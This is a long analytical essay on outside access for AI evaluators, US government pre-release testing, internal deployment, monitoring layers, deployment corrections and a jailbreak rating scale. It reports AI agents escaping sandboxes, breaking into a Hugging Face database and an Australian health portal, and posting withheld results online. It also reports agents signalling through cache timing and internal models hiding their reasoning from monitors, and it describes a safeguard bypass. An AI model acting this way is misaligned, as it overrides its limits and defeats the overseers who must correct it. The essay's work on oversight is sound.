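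Bucknall and Trager found that basic sampling, preferably after some fine-tuning, was enough for many evaluations at the time. The apparent conflict with Casper and colleagues mostly reflects the questions evaluators were asking. A tester can find out whether a model solves a set of hacking problems by giving it the problems, but needs much more access to establish that it has no hidden ability. Ruling out hidden abilities has become more pressing since 2023, because some models now recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

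Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API" with extra functions for trusted researchers. Most of the researchers' requests are modest. They want to know which model they are using, how large it is and roughly how the company trained it. They also want a version to stay available after its successor comes out, so they can finish or repeat a study. Some had dropped whole lines of research because they lacked access to suitable models.

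CSET funds Liang and Ho's work on what access an audit needs, and an answer would help lawmakers. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, point out that nobody has agreed on what this means in practice. Researchers also define the levels of access differently. Hurel and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues place it above that level, so a company that advertises grey-box access may or may not let evaluators fine-tune its model.

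### What developers fear, and the RUSI matrix

A model's weights can leak once an outside evaluator has them. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer's training methods are even easier to leak, since a useful description might fit on a few pages. Training data can contain personal information, and so can records of customers' conversations, which are some of the best evidence of how people use a model.

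Evaluators have secrets as well, including private test questions and classified tests.

Security probably doesn't explain all of the developers' reluctance. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that some large AI companies are fairly open while others give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. These companies presumably face many of the same thieves, so some of the difference is probably by choice.

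Hurel and her co-authors wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, including some from AI companies and evaluation organisations. Their main product is an access–risk matrix, a table that sets types of access against types of security risk. They rate a risk "high" when the access is a primary means of attack and the attack would be significantly harder without it.

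| What the evaluator can use | Risks that Hurel and colleagues rate high |
|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Getting around safeguards |
| Weights and internal states, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Weights and internal states, to change | Tampering; getting around safeguards; use of the model to cause harm; access that outlasts the evaluation |
| System settings | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the model's abilities; accidental exposure |
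| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and systems | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the evaluation |

A developer could use the matrix to match its precautions to an evaluator's request. If an evaluator asks to read internal test results, the main danger is a careless leak, and much of that risk would be addressed by secure storage and a duty to report incidents. A request to change the weights calls for far stricter controls. The matrix covers only closed models and private evaluators, so it does not apply to government testers.

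The table has no column for what an evaluation would gain from each kind of access. A developer who wants to refuse access can find a reason in all but one of the rows. The ratings also don't account for who else already has the same access. Sending requests and seeing the answers is rated "high" for circumventing safeguards, but after a public release every customer can do this, and a vetted evaluator adds hardly anything to that risk. The rating matters mainly before release, or when the evaluator gets a version without safeguards.

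Google's support is worth knowing about, given what it told the EU in 2021. I don't think it has visibly tilted the conclusions, though.

Hurel and colleagues argue for protections that fit each evaluation instead of blanket restrictions. They recommend credentials that expire automatically, security screening for staff, computing environments that block file exports, and logging and review of evaluators' sessions. Reviewing the logs helps detect theft, but a developer that reads them also learns the test questions and could train its next model to pass them.

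### Examining a model without taking a copy

The simplest solution is a secure site. The evaluator works in a controlled room or on the developer's machines, with full access to the model but no way to take it away. The evaluator has to trust that the machines hold the right model, and the developer can watch the work.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run whatever analysis they like through an interface but can't copy the weights. In their comparison, this permits every test that full white-box access does. If they are right, the risk that evaluators might steal the weights isn't enough reason for a developer to refuse those tests.

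An evaluator could still try to smuggle the weights out through the results, so the developer would want to limit how much data leaves. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so copying it under a limit of one gigabyte a day would take 2,000 days. The same limit would not protect a short description of the training method.

A remote audit can work in a similar way:

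1. The evaluator writes a test as a program and tries it out on a harmless substitute.
2. The developer checks that the program won't reveal anything it shouldn't.
3. The developer runs the program on the real model.
4. The evaluator receives only the results that both sides agreed to share.

OpenMined builds software for such arrangements. In this basic version, the developer sees the test at the second step, and the evaluator has to trust the developer at the third. Both problems can be reduced with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer's hardware that even the machine's owner can't easily read. The enclave can issue a signed record of which program it ran. Each side then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the other side.

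Cryptography can replace some of that trust too. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) presents a procedure in which the developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights and training data, which hides them but prevents the developer from swapping them later. The developer then runs the audit privately and publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the calculation used the committed model without learning the weights. The researchers demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than frontier models.

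A valid proof shows that the developer ran the stated test on the stated model, but not that the test was any good. Customers would need further evidence that they are using the same model. These tools also do little to answer outside-the-box questions, such as why a company ignored a worrying result. To find that out, an evaluator will have to talk to people and read their messages.

### Testing by the US government

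The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing arrangement. The agencies would develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

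Thirty days is long enough for a lot of automated testing and red-teaming. But the designation depends only on hacking ability, so the kind of bad behavior that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra would not bring a model under the scheme.

A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside check. Developers can't examine classified tests or confirm that officials apply them equally to every company. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who gain a commercial advantage from early access.

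Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would run the tests and report to the NSA, which would keep the final decision. The suggested budget is $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. These centres already do classified work and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be a better check on technical mistakes than on political pressure.

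### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a version of this process before the 60 days were up. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch in late June. At the government's request, it then began with a limited preview and told officials which partners were taking part. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that there were about 20 partners.

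Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, did additional testing before the administration approved OpenAI's broad launch. OpenAI also sent technical staff to answer officials' questions, so the testers had some outside-the-box access as well as access to the model. This account of the approval rests on one unnamed source, and Business Standard's *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model* adds that Reuters could not immediately verify it. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

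OpenAI delayed a general release by about two weeks because government officials asked it to. It is less clear whether the tests affected anything, because a clearance doesn't show what the testers found or what finding would have led them to object. The request was also somewhat less voluntary than the order suggests. Two weeks earlier, the same government had forced Anthropic to restrict its newest models, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

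OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step. According to Fortune (2026), the company did not want this kind of government access to become the "long-term default" and was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic says that the US government, AISI and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release on 9 June, as part of thousands of hours of red-teaming. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

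The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The researchers needed only black-box access. Although evaluators need deeper access to rule out a danger, a few well-chosen prompts can be enough to get a model withdrawn.

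Anthropic replied with a marginal-risk argument. It reported that in its own tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and at the time of the suspension Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on Anthropic's account of both the government's concern and the evidence against it.

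Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, around 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models four days later. Engadget cites a *Financial Times* report that the commerce secretary said this was because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them.

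CAISI's testers could examine the safeguards directly, which is better than judging them from refusals alone, and their work probably helped end the suspension. It is less clear that the suspension was justified. If the government's testers had been satisfied with the safeguards before the launch, a narrow bypass of a kind Anthropic had openly predicted was weak grounds for withdrawing the model. If not, they had no formal means of stopping the release, and the department had to use export controls, which were poorly suited to the problem.

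Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be to justify action. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have started drafting a scale with four criteria: how much the bypass lets attackers do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A shared scale would be useful, but someone other than the developer has to apply it when the developer's product is at stake.

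Anthropic has also promised the government earlier access to models, and their safeguards, when those models substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security. It will provide computing power and assign technical staff to work with the testers. It did not promise to hold back a model if the testers object, but it says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

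### GPT-6 Astra and the embedded evaluators

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but reported its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. The work may still have influenced the release, because testers often tell a developer what they have found long before they publish, and the developer can fix problems quietly. But customers and other governments could not use the report to judge the release when it happened, and AISI has no power to stop a company that disagrees with it. Publishing on the day of release would be an easy improvement, provided the developer supplies a nearly final model early enough, since results from an early version may not apply to the one that people eventually use.

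One way to deal with late access is to put evaluators inside the company permanently. Amodei called for this in September 2026, and Anthropic pledged to do it without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, promised to match the commitment. Unlike a remote auditor, an embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and internal use, read the company's own test results, and ask staff why they dismissed a warning. Embedding evaluators would also help with models the company never releases.

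Outside evaluators who work in a company's offices every day, under its confidentiality rules, may come to share its view of what is reasonable. A company that dislikes their conclusions can also decline to renew the contract. Bank supervisors and financial auditors face similar pressures, although the law gives them some protection.

OpenAI's later agreement to give four outside firms "deep access" goes further than black-box testing, but "deep access" is no more exact a term than "sufficient access". Amodei's call in November for legislation suggests he doesn't expect voluntary pledges to be enough. A law or contract would need to specify what evaluators may see without asking, whether they may publish it, and what the company must do if they object to a release.

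## Monitoring and correction, inside the company and after release

Outside evaluators usually examine a model for a few weeks, but people may use it for years, starting with the developer's own staff. Somebody has to notice and correct the problems that the tests missed. That work starts before release, because a model can do harm while only employees have access to it.

### Risks from an unreleased model

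Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predict in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will first use their most advanced AI systems internally. Most of these researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Their reasoning is largely economic. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can do part of their job is worth a lot to the company. The first company to automate research may also pull further ahead, and could then prefer to keep its best system from customers and rivals, perhaps for as long as it uses that system.

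The internal version may lack safeguards that the public version has, and staff may give it more tools and permissions. The company may also use it to help build its successor. Stix and colleagues worry most that a scheming system, one that covertly pursues its own aims, could do this work without anyone noticing. Their other main scenario is a company gaining so much power from automated research that it can disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders know what has happened.

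Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had little public evidence about internal use. Later disclosures support part of their prediction. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, agent tasks and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. This shows that a model can be in serious use without ever going through a public release decision. It doesn't show that the company is hoarding its best work, because Anthropic said it trains many exploratory versions that it never means to sell.

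Withholding a model stops strangers from misusing it through an API, but a thief or a malicious employee could still misuse it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that researchers often work with versions whose safeguards the company has removed. A model could also quietly sabotage the experiments it helps to run, for example by hiding inconvenient results.

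Staff at the companies share some of these concerns. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources for Mills's report for Axios on 24 November 2026 described internal models that had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Outsiders can't check how often this happened. Exame adds that some of these models may never reach the public. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories, though neither company had announced this. Keeping them there would reduce public misuse but leave staff relying on models whose explanations they can't trust.

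Stix and colleagues recommend that companies extend their frontier safety policies to internal use, test models for scheming before staff can use them, and set tiers of access according to need. They want an internal team to monitor use and a separate board to supervise deployment decisions. They also recommend telling selected government agencies what the systems can do and planning with governments for emergencies. FRG's latest call also covers internal deployment.

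### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had left off their usual safeguards because it expected the isolated test environment to contain the models. The models escaped and broke into a Hugging Face database that, according to Transformer, held the test answers among other things. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they escaped through a software vulnerability.

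Neither version was available to the public, but the break-in still affected another company, Hugging Face. Keeping the models internal had protected it only as long as the sandbox contained them.

The day before OpenAI announced its models' role in the attack, it described the failures of the long-running model whose problems had appeared only when staff used it. In one case reported by Transformer, the model was told to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI then added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. The monitor follows the whole session, so it is good at catching a plan made of harmless-looking steps. But the user wants the job finished, so they may not be the best person to decide whether an alarm is false.

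### Isolation, monitoring and a way to stop

On 18 November, OpenAI described how it had rebuilt its research systems since the attack. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to escape these controls so that the company can find weaknesses first.

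After July, OpenAI kept a few limited connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that the testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents also found ways out of the virtual machines and learned to pass messages to each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws and gave its models an "offline world" of stored web pages to practise on. It plans to keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't explained how good those safeguards must be.

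Employees can't do much useful work with a model that is cut off from everything. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can let internally deployed models use the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At this stage the company depends more on monitoring, which now covers all internal deployments that use tools. It works in layers, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains:

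1. Activation probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. Reviewer models read its reasoning and its use of tools.
3. Investigative agents read the full transcript and judge whether a person should step in.
4. Human responders examine the alert and act on it.

In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If responders could not rule out a likely breach of a critical boundary within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

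Three incidents show how much the delays can vary.

| Incident | How long detection took | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack, replayed with the new monitors | About 30 minutes after the escape | More than 30 hours would have remained before the break-in |
| A model in training reaches the internet, 20 September | About 15 minutes | A person began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later; the run stopped after about two and a half hours |
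| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian health services portal without authorisation, 18 June | 54 days | OpenAI informed the Australian government 30 days after that |

The replay is encouraging, but it is the easiest of the three tests because OpenAI had studied the attack before it ran the new monitors on the recording. September's incident was a test in real conditions. The model had found a gap in how the company handled DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to query an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this quickly but took much longer to stop the run. That delay is hard to reconcile with August's 30-minute rule unless responders first thought the alert was minor.

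They may have had reason to. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found other cases of agents reaching outside services this way, and that the monitors had underrated how serious some of them were. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had counted as a sign that it had never got out.

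In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj 2026) describes how it works. Each job that runs an agent must have an approved safety case and gets an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks that number with Control Room. If someone cancels the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request, so a breakdown can't leave the models running unsupervised.

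This is better than relying on each research team to build its own off switch. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, and most of the delay in September came before that. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often the system has stopped a job or how many false alerts led to a stop.

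The monitors also depend partly on what the model writes down. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good to a grader, it may learn to write reasoning that looks good and do something else. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders never see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend storing transcripts where neither people nor agents can alter them. These precautions don't solve the problem. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better both at its work and at avoiding monitoring. Activation probes are worth having because they rely less on what the model writes, but a developer still needs evidence that they work on a model that hides its reasoning.

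### How much monitoring an agent needs

Monitoring an agent can cost as much as running it, so companies have to choose where to do it thoroughly. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers a framework for this choice. Real-time failure detection here means automated systems that watch an agent as it works, flag anything unusual, and then stop the agent or call a person. A CSET grant provided seed funding for the work, according to the nonprofit's *Agents of Change*, and the paper's authors include people from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and CSET.

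Three factors determine how much of this an agent needs.

| Factor | Calls for more monitoring | Calls for less |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how bad a failure could be | The agent handles sensitive personal or financial data, affects someone's health or safety, or can change critical code | It schedules meetings or summarises text |
| Reversibility: how easily someone could undo it | It moves money, deletes data or sends messages | It works in a sandbox or test environment |
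| Affordances: what its design lets it do | It chooses and combines tools by itself, remembers earlier sessions and makes long plans | It follows a set workflow with a fixed list of tools |

Suppose a hospital has one AI agent that drafts payments to suppliers and another that sends them. Both might run on the same model and make the same mistakes. An employee can correct a wrong amount in a draft, so checking a sample each week may be enough for the first agent. The second needs a check before every payment, because an alert five minutes later may be too late to get the money back. If the second agent can also choose its own tools and remember past sessions, a small error in one step can spread to later ones, so somebody also needs to watch the whole sequence.

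OpenAI's internal agents are at the demanding end of all three factors because they can change important code, send data out of the company, and choose their own tools.

The framework mainly concerns agents that fail to do what their users want. Developers also have to watch for misuse, where the agent may be doing exactly what its user wants. Even for failures, the three factors show where monitoring is most necessary but not whether a particular monitor is good enough. Partnership on AI says that judging monitors needs much more research.

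Srikumar, who leads Partnership on AI's safety programme, argues that constraints work only against failures that somebody predicted, so a company can't save the expense of monitoring its agents by restricting them tightly. September's incident supports her argument. OpenAI had meant to cut the model off from the internet, and the monitors revealed the gap.

### Finding ten sessions in a million

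After release, the developer of a hosted model can log each request and answer, the account involved and, for an agent, the tools it used. Some safeguards, such as the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, act immediately. Others search the logs later for patterns that no single request would reveal.

Hacking is especially difficult to police because criminals and security staff ask for the same things. Anthropic divides requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as turning a flaw into a working attack, even though security professionals do this every day. The classifiers should allow benign uses, such as fixing known flaws. Anthropic also wants to allow much low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but it deliberately blocks a large fraction of it, along with some benign requests,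 as a "safety margin" against letting harmful requests through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

False alarms are a large problem because harmful use is rare. Suppose 10 sessions in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 1,100 points to a harmful session. At five minutes per flag, human review would take over 800 hours.

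A developer can adjust the monitor or add more monitors after it. The table applies if each additional monitor has the same error rates and checks only the sessions that the previous one flagged.

| Method | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| One stricter monitor (catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 5 | 100 | 1 in 21 |
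| Two monitors in a row | 8.1 | 100 | 1 in 13 |
| Three monitors in a row | 7.3 | 1 | 7 in 8 |

This is why layered systems like OpenAI's first check everything with a method that takes little compute, and people review only what is left. The last row is too optimistic because it assumes the monitors make unrelated mistakes. All three may wrongly flag a lecturer who asks for examples of malicious code, or miss an attacker's well-disguised request. Each extra layer is also another chance to miss real misuse.

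Reviewing whole accounts can help much more. Suppose all ten harmful sessions come from one account and every account has ten sessions. Reviewers who look only at accounts with at least five flags will almost certainly find the attacker. If false alarms were random, they would hardly ever bother an innocent customer. In practice, the lecturer's account would still be selected for review, and a careful attacker would spread the work over many accounts.

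The developer's response to a flag matters as much as the flag's accuracy. Suspending every flagged account in the original example would penalize the users behind about 10,000 harmless sessions to stop nine harmful ones. Passing flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, is much milder for an innocent user, so the developer can accept many more false positives.

### Records that customers would rather not leave

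A developer can connect one session with another only if it has kept records of both. Anthropic keeps records for Fable 5 for 30 days, which is long enough to link the steps of an attack that takes a week, but not steps taken five weeks apart. OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's June intrusion in Australia, which it found by reviewing records of its models' past activity. The review would have missed the intrusion if OpenAI had deleted those records after 30 days.

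Customers have good reasons to want shorter retention anyway. Their requests may contain medical notes, unpublished research or a client's secrets, and a false alarm may lead someone at the developer to read them. In the example with one monitor, reviewers would open 10,000 innocent sessions to find nine harmful ones. Stored records can also reach people neither the customer nor the developer intended. Artificial Ignorance's *AI Roundup 147* reports that a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other news outlets.

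A developer can compromise by deleting most sessions quickly and keeping flagged ones for longer, or by having software do the early reviews so that people read very little. It can also keep the time, account and type of each flag after deleting the text. This record would be enough to find the account with ten harmful sessions, but not to prove what its owner had done.

These methods work only for activity that the developer can see. When another firm builds a product on a model, the developer may see that product's thousands of users as one large customer. Suspending that customer would cut off all of them, so the developer needs the firm to do some of the monitoring or to pass on an anonymous ID for each user.

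### A ladder of corrections

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out how a developer can respond once it has confirmed a problem. The paper draws on incident response in cybersecurity and other industries. Its options can be ordered roughly from narrowest to broadest.

| Correction | What the developer does | When it would fit |
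|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Suspends an account, or admits only approved ones | A few people are misusing the model |
| Limit frequency | Caps how many requests each user can make | The harm depends on volume, as with mass phishing |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filters certain answers or removes a tool | One ability is dangerous and the rest are not |
| Restrict uses | Forbids the model in certain applications | It is unreliable in, say, medical work |
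| Withdraw the model | Takes it offline for everyone and, in an extreme case, deletes it | The danger is severe and no narrower step contains it |

O'Brien, Ee and Williams want developers to prepare for such incidents with a team, a plan, and contracts warning customers that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model. Without that warning, a hospital that has built its records system on the model will learn of the possibility only when it happens, and the developer, knowing this, will hesitate to act.

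The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows what happens when a developer can't apply a narrower restriction. The government's order covered only some users, but Anthropic couldn't tell which ones they were, so it had to suspend the model for everyone. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* puts the interruption at three weeks. The new classifier, a much narrower correction, dealt with the original complaint.

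Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, is often less disruptive than full withdrawal, but it helps only if the older model doesn't have the same fault. With agents, the developer may also have to deal with the effects of past actions, because disabling an agent doesn't return a payment or restore a deleted file. According to Mediafax, OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations that its agents had bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and expects its review of past activity to take months.

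O'Brien, Ee and Williams limit their proposal to models whose developers control access, because the corrections are largely unenforceable once weights are published. Some corrections are still possible. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can log requests, suspend accounts and stop offering a model. A site such as Hugging Face can take down altered copies whose makers advertise that they have removed the safeguards. The original developer can also publish a corrected version and explain the fault. This helps users who want a safe model, such as a hospital, but an attacker will keep using the old version.

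A developer can also warn the people an attacker would target. If it learns that its open-weight model is good at exploiting one kind of flaw, it can tell software suppliers to look for that flaw in their own products. These measures reduce the harm from careless users and unskilled attackers, but they do very little against a competent group that runs the model on its own computers.

### Rating a jailbreak

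Developers constantly hear of jailbreaks and can't treat each one as an emergency. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for ranking those that concern hacking. According to the paper, companies without a common method may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend time on minor ones while serious ones wait.

The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 in each of four categories. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains what a 0 and a 3 mean in each category.

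| Category | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gains nothing over existing tools and models | The model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
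| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling. Without those limits, simply adding the scores could rank a useless jailbreak above a dangerous one, as two invented cases show. The first scores 0 for capability gain, 1 for scope and 3 for each of the other two, a total of 7. The second unlocks everything the model can do, but only experts can use it and it is very expensive to find, so it scores 3, 3, 0 and 0, a total of 6.

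Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon researchers' technique was close to the first case. It gave attackers almost nothing new, and anyone could type the prompt, which Techzine reports amounted to "fix this code". A developer would handle a report of a jailbreak with that rating through its ordinary process. For the second jailbreak, the developer would need to work urgently on the classifiers and perhaps remove a feature until they are ready. If somebody then posted the technique online, its discovery score would jump from 0 to 3, and the developer might have to restrict the model to vetted users.

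Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time of scoring. Anthropic's earlier draft used the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

This moving baseline makes sense for choosing what to fix first, because blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere protects nobody. But it's a poor way to judge whether a model is safe because, as with marginal risk, the ratings can fall while the total danger grows.

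The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and is still testing whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly. Agreement is especially important for capability gain, where one wrong score can change the whole result. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the system while this work continues.

A shared scale could also help outsiders who report jailbreaks. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to such reports but dispute how serious they are, set their own timetable for updates and don't guarantee that they will act. He leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release, so he is describing how they treat a well-connected organisation. With the Forum's scale, a researcher could at least point to the disputed score and show evidence for a higher one, but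 still couldn't make the developer fix the problem by a certain date.

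## Whether funded tools change release decisions

A researcher can use the Frontier Model Forum's scale to argue that a jailbreak is serious, but the developer decides what to do about it. Funders who pay for release tools have the same problem. The argument for their grants depends on four claims:

1. Release tools are public goods, so many people benefit from them but no single company has enough reason to pay for them.
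2. Developers therefore build too few of them, or keep them private.
3. Outsiders can build useful ones without full access to the companies' models.
4. Developers will use the results, or the people who hold developers to account will.

### Who would pay for a release tool

A published method for testing a model is what economists call a public good, because one developer's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Suppose a method costs $750,000 to develop, the maximum grant under CSET's 2024 call, and would save each of five developers $300,000 by preventing mistakes. Together they would save $1.5 million, twice the cost. But a developer that paid for the method alone would lose $450,000, so none of them would build it without a grant.

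If the method were worth $2 million to one of the developers, that company would build it anyway, and the main effect of a grant would be to get the method published. A funder therefore needs a rough idea of what would exist without its money.

Some release tools also become less useful once everyone has them. To make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, Wallace and colleagues trained it partly on the biology and chemistry questions in WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge. This was a sensible way to imitate an attacker, but WMDP could no longer measure what that version of the model knew. They also used Cybench to decide when to stop the hacking training, and kept a separate set of problems for the final measurement. Published questions can also end up in a model's ordinary training data by accident. To keep such a test useful, somebody has to keep part of it secret, decide who may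 run it and write new questions. That costs money for as long as the test is in use, but a grant usually ends with the project.

### What developers already publish

CSET complained in 2024 that much of this work happened behind closed doors, which was more clearly true then than it is now. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release and to share new benchmarks. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and OpenAI published its findings in August. The tests covered only models that were already public, so they came too late to affect those models' release.

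Developers share less about methods that others could reuse. Wallace and colleagues described their attack on gpt-oss only in general terms and kept the altered weights private to avoid helping real attackers. This is a good reason, but another developer running the same check would have to rebuild most of it.

DARPA argues that research without an immediate commercial payoff is underfunded because companies neglect it. DARPA is writing about military needs and justifying its own programme, and its argument applies only partly to release tools. Companies have commercial reasons to test their models, since a company whose agents break into other firms' systems can lose customers and end up in court. They have much less reason to build tests that would embarrass them, or a common scale on which they might rank below their rivals, so grants are easiest to justify for that work.

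### Building tools without full access

Outsiders have built useful tools with very little access. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when made directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google responded to the disclosure by building its own manipulation tests, and Gemini's compliance on those subjects fell by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge funds FAR.AI's work, so it has an interest in showing that the work was effective, but the claim is specific enough for Google to dispute.

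Research on durable safeguards needs model weights, but it can use those of small public models. Qi and colleagues found serious faults in two published defences this way. Such results are harder to apply to frontier models. Filtering worked much better on the small models in *Deep Ignorance* than on gpt-oss, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily find out how much of the difference came from model size.

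A funder's rules can make the problem worse. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* states that the fund's first awards would go only to projects on deployed versions of models. Those projects could inform the release of a successor, but the developer had already decided to release the model being studied.

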